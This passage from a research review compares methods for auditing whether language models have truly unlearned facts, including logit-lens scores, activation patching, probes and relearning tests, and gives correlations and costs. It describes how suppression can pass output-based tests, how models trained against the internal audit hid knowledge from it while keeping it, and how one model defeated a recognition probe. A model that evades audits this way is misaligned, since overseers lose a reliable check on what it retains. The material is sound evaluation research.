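Kaleem cites *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) as having found the same gap, but the cited figure shows the opposite. The paper measured loss, which falls as the correct answer becomes more likely. Models that passed a common unlearning test had a loss on held-out forgotten facts 2.82 nats below the untaught level, so they retained some information about those facts. The paper also found that gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss on forgotten facts far above the untaught level, which does support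 Kaleem.

An abnormally low probability shows that someone trained the model against the answer, but it doesn't show that the model still contains the fact. A developer could remove a fact completely and still leave its answer far too unlikely. Even then, the low probability can be a privacy problem. If the model gives the woman's true birth city a much lower probability than the other eleven cities, anyone who sees the probabilities can guess it by choosing the lowest.

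A developer could also avoid the signal by suppressing the answer by the right amount. Yang and Yeung took models that still knew the facts and subtracted 10 from the output scores of the answers that were supposed to be forgotten. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed all their output-based tests. They say that relearning would expose such a model at once, because the knowledge is untouched.

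### Can an audit predict recovery?

If a test that leaves the model unchanged could predict how easily knowledge returns, developers might not need to fine-tune every candidate model. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Measure, Don't Optimize* on 398 public models that had unlearned some of TOFU's fictional authors with one of eight methods.

Their audit, J-Access, uses a modified logit lens. Before applying the output matrix, it multiplies the middle layer's activations by a matrix that estimates how the later layers would transform them. The researchers ask about a forgotten author without giving the name. If the model doesn't produce the name, they check whether any part of it is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the layers they examine. The score places the result between two reference models:

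J-Access = (suppressed model's rate − untaught model's rate) / (original model's rate − untaught model's rate)

If the name appears for 80 per cent of questions in the original model, 60 per cent in the suppressed one and 20 per cent in the untaught one, the score is (60 − 20)/(80 − 20), or .67. The median score among the 398 models was .69, and 85 per cent had a higher rate than the untaught model. Models that had learned to say "I don't know" through ordinary fine-tuning had a median of 1.00. The median for NPO was 0, which is consistent with the low lens readings Kaleem found.

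Song and colleagues then fine-tuned a selection of these models on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. They measured each model's revival rate, the share of previously missing answers that returned, and subtracted the rate for an untaught model given the same training. They also recorded how many steps each model took for its average probability on the held-out answers to reach half of the original model's. The table gives Spearman's rank correlations between these two measures and the audit score before fine-tuning.

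| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Steps to recover, all fine-tuned models | −.70 |
| Excess revival, all fine-tuned models | +.35 |
| Excess revival, allowing for forgetting score and general ability | +.33 |
| Excess revival, within each unlearning method | +.45 |
| The same, with words from the answers added to the names | +.71 |
| Excess revival, only models that passed the forgetting test | +.18 |

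Models with more internal access therefore tended to recover sooner, and the audit predicted the speed of recovery better than its extent. The correlation within methods shows that the audit does more than separate weak methods from strong ones. But a developer would most want a prediction for models that already appear to have forgotten, and for these the correlation was only .18, which is too weak for the audit to replace a relearning test.

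The audit could not predict which facts would return. Its AUROC for individual questions was .504 with the measure that Song and colleagues had chosen in advance and .555 with the version that includes words from the answers. The probability of the answer before fine-tuning was a slightly better predictor, at .582. Adding the audit to the other predictors raised the AUROC by only .0002.

Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route that many facts share. Fine-tuning on a few facts reopens it, and details of the new training determine which other facts come back. Yoon and colleagues' experiment with shared answer templates would fit this explanation. If this explanation is right, the audit can provide evidence about the block without revealing much about the facts behind it.

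*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) also found strong positive correlations between an internal measure of leftover knowledge and the success of attacks in models of up to seven billion parameters. So the tests can identify the same models as vulnerable even when they give different results for a particular fact.

### Training against the audit

An internal score that predicts recovery is a tempting training target. Song and colleagues added a term to the unlearning objective that penalizes internal access, and trained models at three penalty strengths, with three seeds each. In the table, the patching score is Lee, Kim and Jo's measure, where 1 means the knowledge is erased to the level of a model that was never taught it. The last four rows are models trained without the penalty, chosen for their high or low patching scores.

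| Model | J-Access | Patching score | Facts revived by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | .67 | .75 | 28.3% |
| Penalty of 5 | .57 | .78 | 34.7% |
| Penalty of 10 | .55 | .76 | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference, high patching score | .09 | .97 | 2.5% |
| Gradient difference, low patching score | .62 | .34 | 80.0% |
| RMU, high patching score | .05 | .99 | 0.0% |
| RMU, low patching score | .59 | .17 | 69.5% |

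The penalty lowered the audit score, but more facts came back after fine-tuning. The patching score hardly changed, so the models had apparently learned to hide the names from the audit without losing the knowledge. General ability also fell from .53 to .47, so the models were not perfectly matched.

In the other four models, a low audit score did go with little recovery. The score became misleading when training targeted it directly. Even without such training, it is only a rough guide, since the model with no penalty and the second gradient-difference model scored .67 and .62 but had very different revival rates. Patching separated those two much better. However, patching can't distinguish thorough removal from excessive damage because its score stops at 1, and the results table gives no general-ability score for the RMU models.

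Training against an internal test sometimes makes forgotten text harder to relearn. Reisizadeh and colleagues added a penalty to NPO that makes the forgotten text harder to recover with trained output matrices. On a benchmark of news articles, the score for word-for-word recall after relearning was 26.8 with the penalty and 41.5 with NPO alone. On TOFU, the score after relearning was 20.4 with or without the penalty. Their method keeps training these matrices as the model changes, which may make them harder to evade than a fixed lens. Evidence that the training worked has to come from a test the model wasn't trained against. Dingeto also trained a model to defeat the recognition probe, and the probe's score fell to the level of unknown questions even though the model kept its knowledge.

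### Cost and access

The tests differ in what they require from the developer as much as in what they detect.

| Test | Access to the model | What else the tester needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | Output probabilities | The correct answers and an untaught model | One pass per question |
| Logit lens | Activations and output matrix | The correct answers and an untaught model | One pass per question, read at each layer |
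| Linear probe | Activations | Many facts with known answers, and an untaught model | Training small classifiers |
| Activation patching | Activations of the suppressed model, and control over the original | The correct answers and preferably an untaught model | One pass per question for each layer |
| Relearning | Permission to fine-tune | Training examples, held-out items and an untaught model | Repeated training runs at several rates and seeds |

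Lee, Kim and Jo needed about 7 seconds on a single graphics card to apply the logit lens to a model with one billion parameters, and 26 seconds for one with eight billion. Patching took 19 and 184 seconds, not counting the calculations for the untaught model, which they could reuse. If no untaught model is available, they suggest using only the fall in probability caused by the suppressed model's activations. This ranked 150 models almost exactly as the full score did (correlation .994), but it doesn't show how close any of them is to a model that never learned the facts.

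Relearning uses the most resources, but it doesn't always require the most access. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without showing them its weights or activations. An outside tester could run a relearning test through such a service but couldn't use a probe, a lens or patching. The tester would have less control over the optimiser and the learning rate, and would need the company to offer an untaught model under the same conditions.
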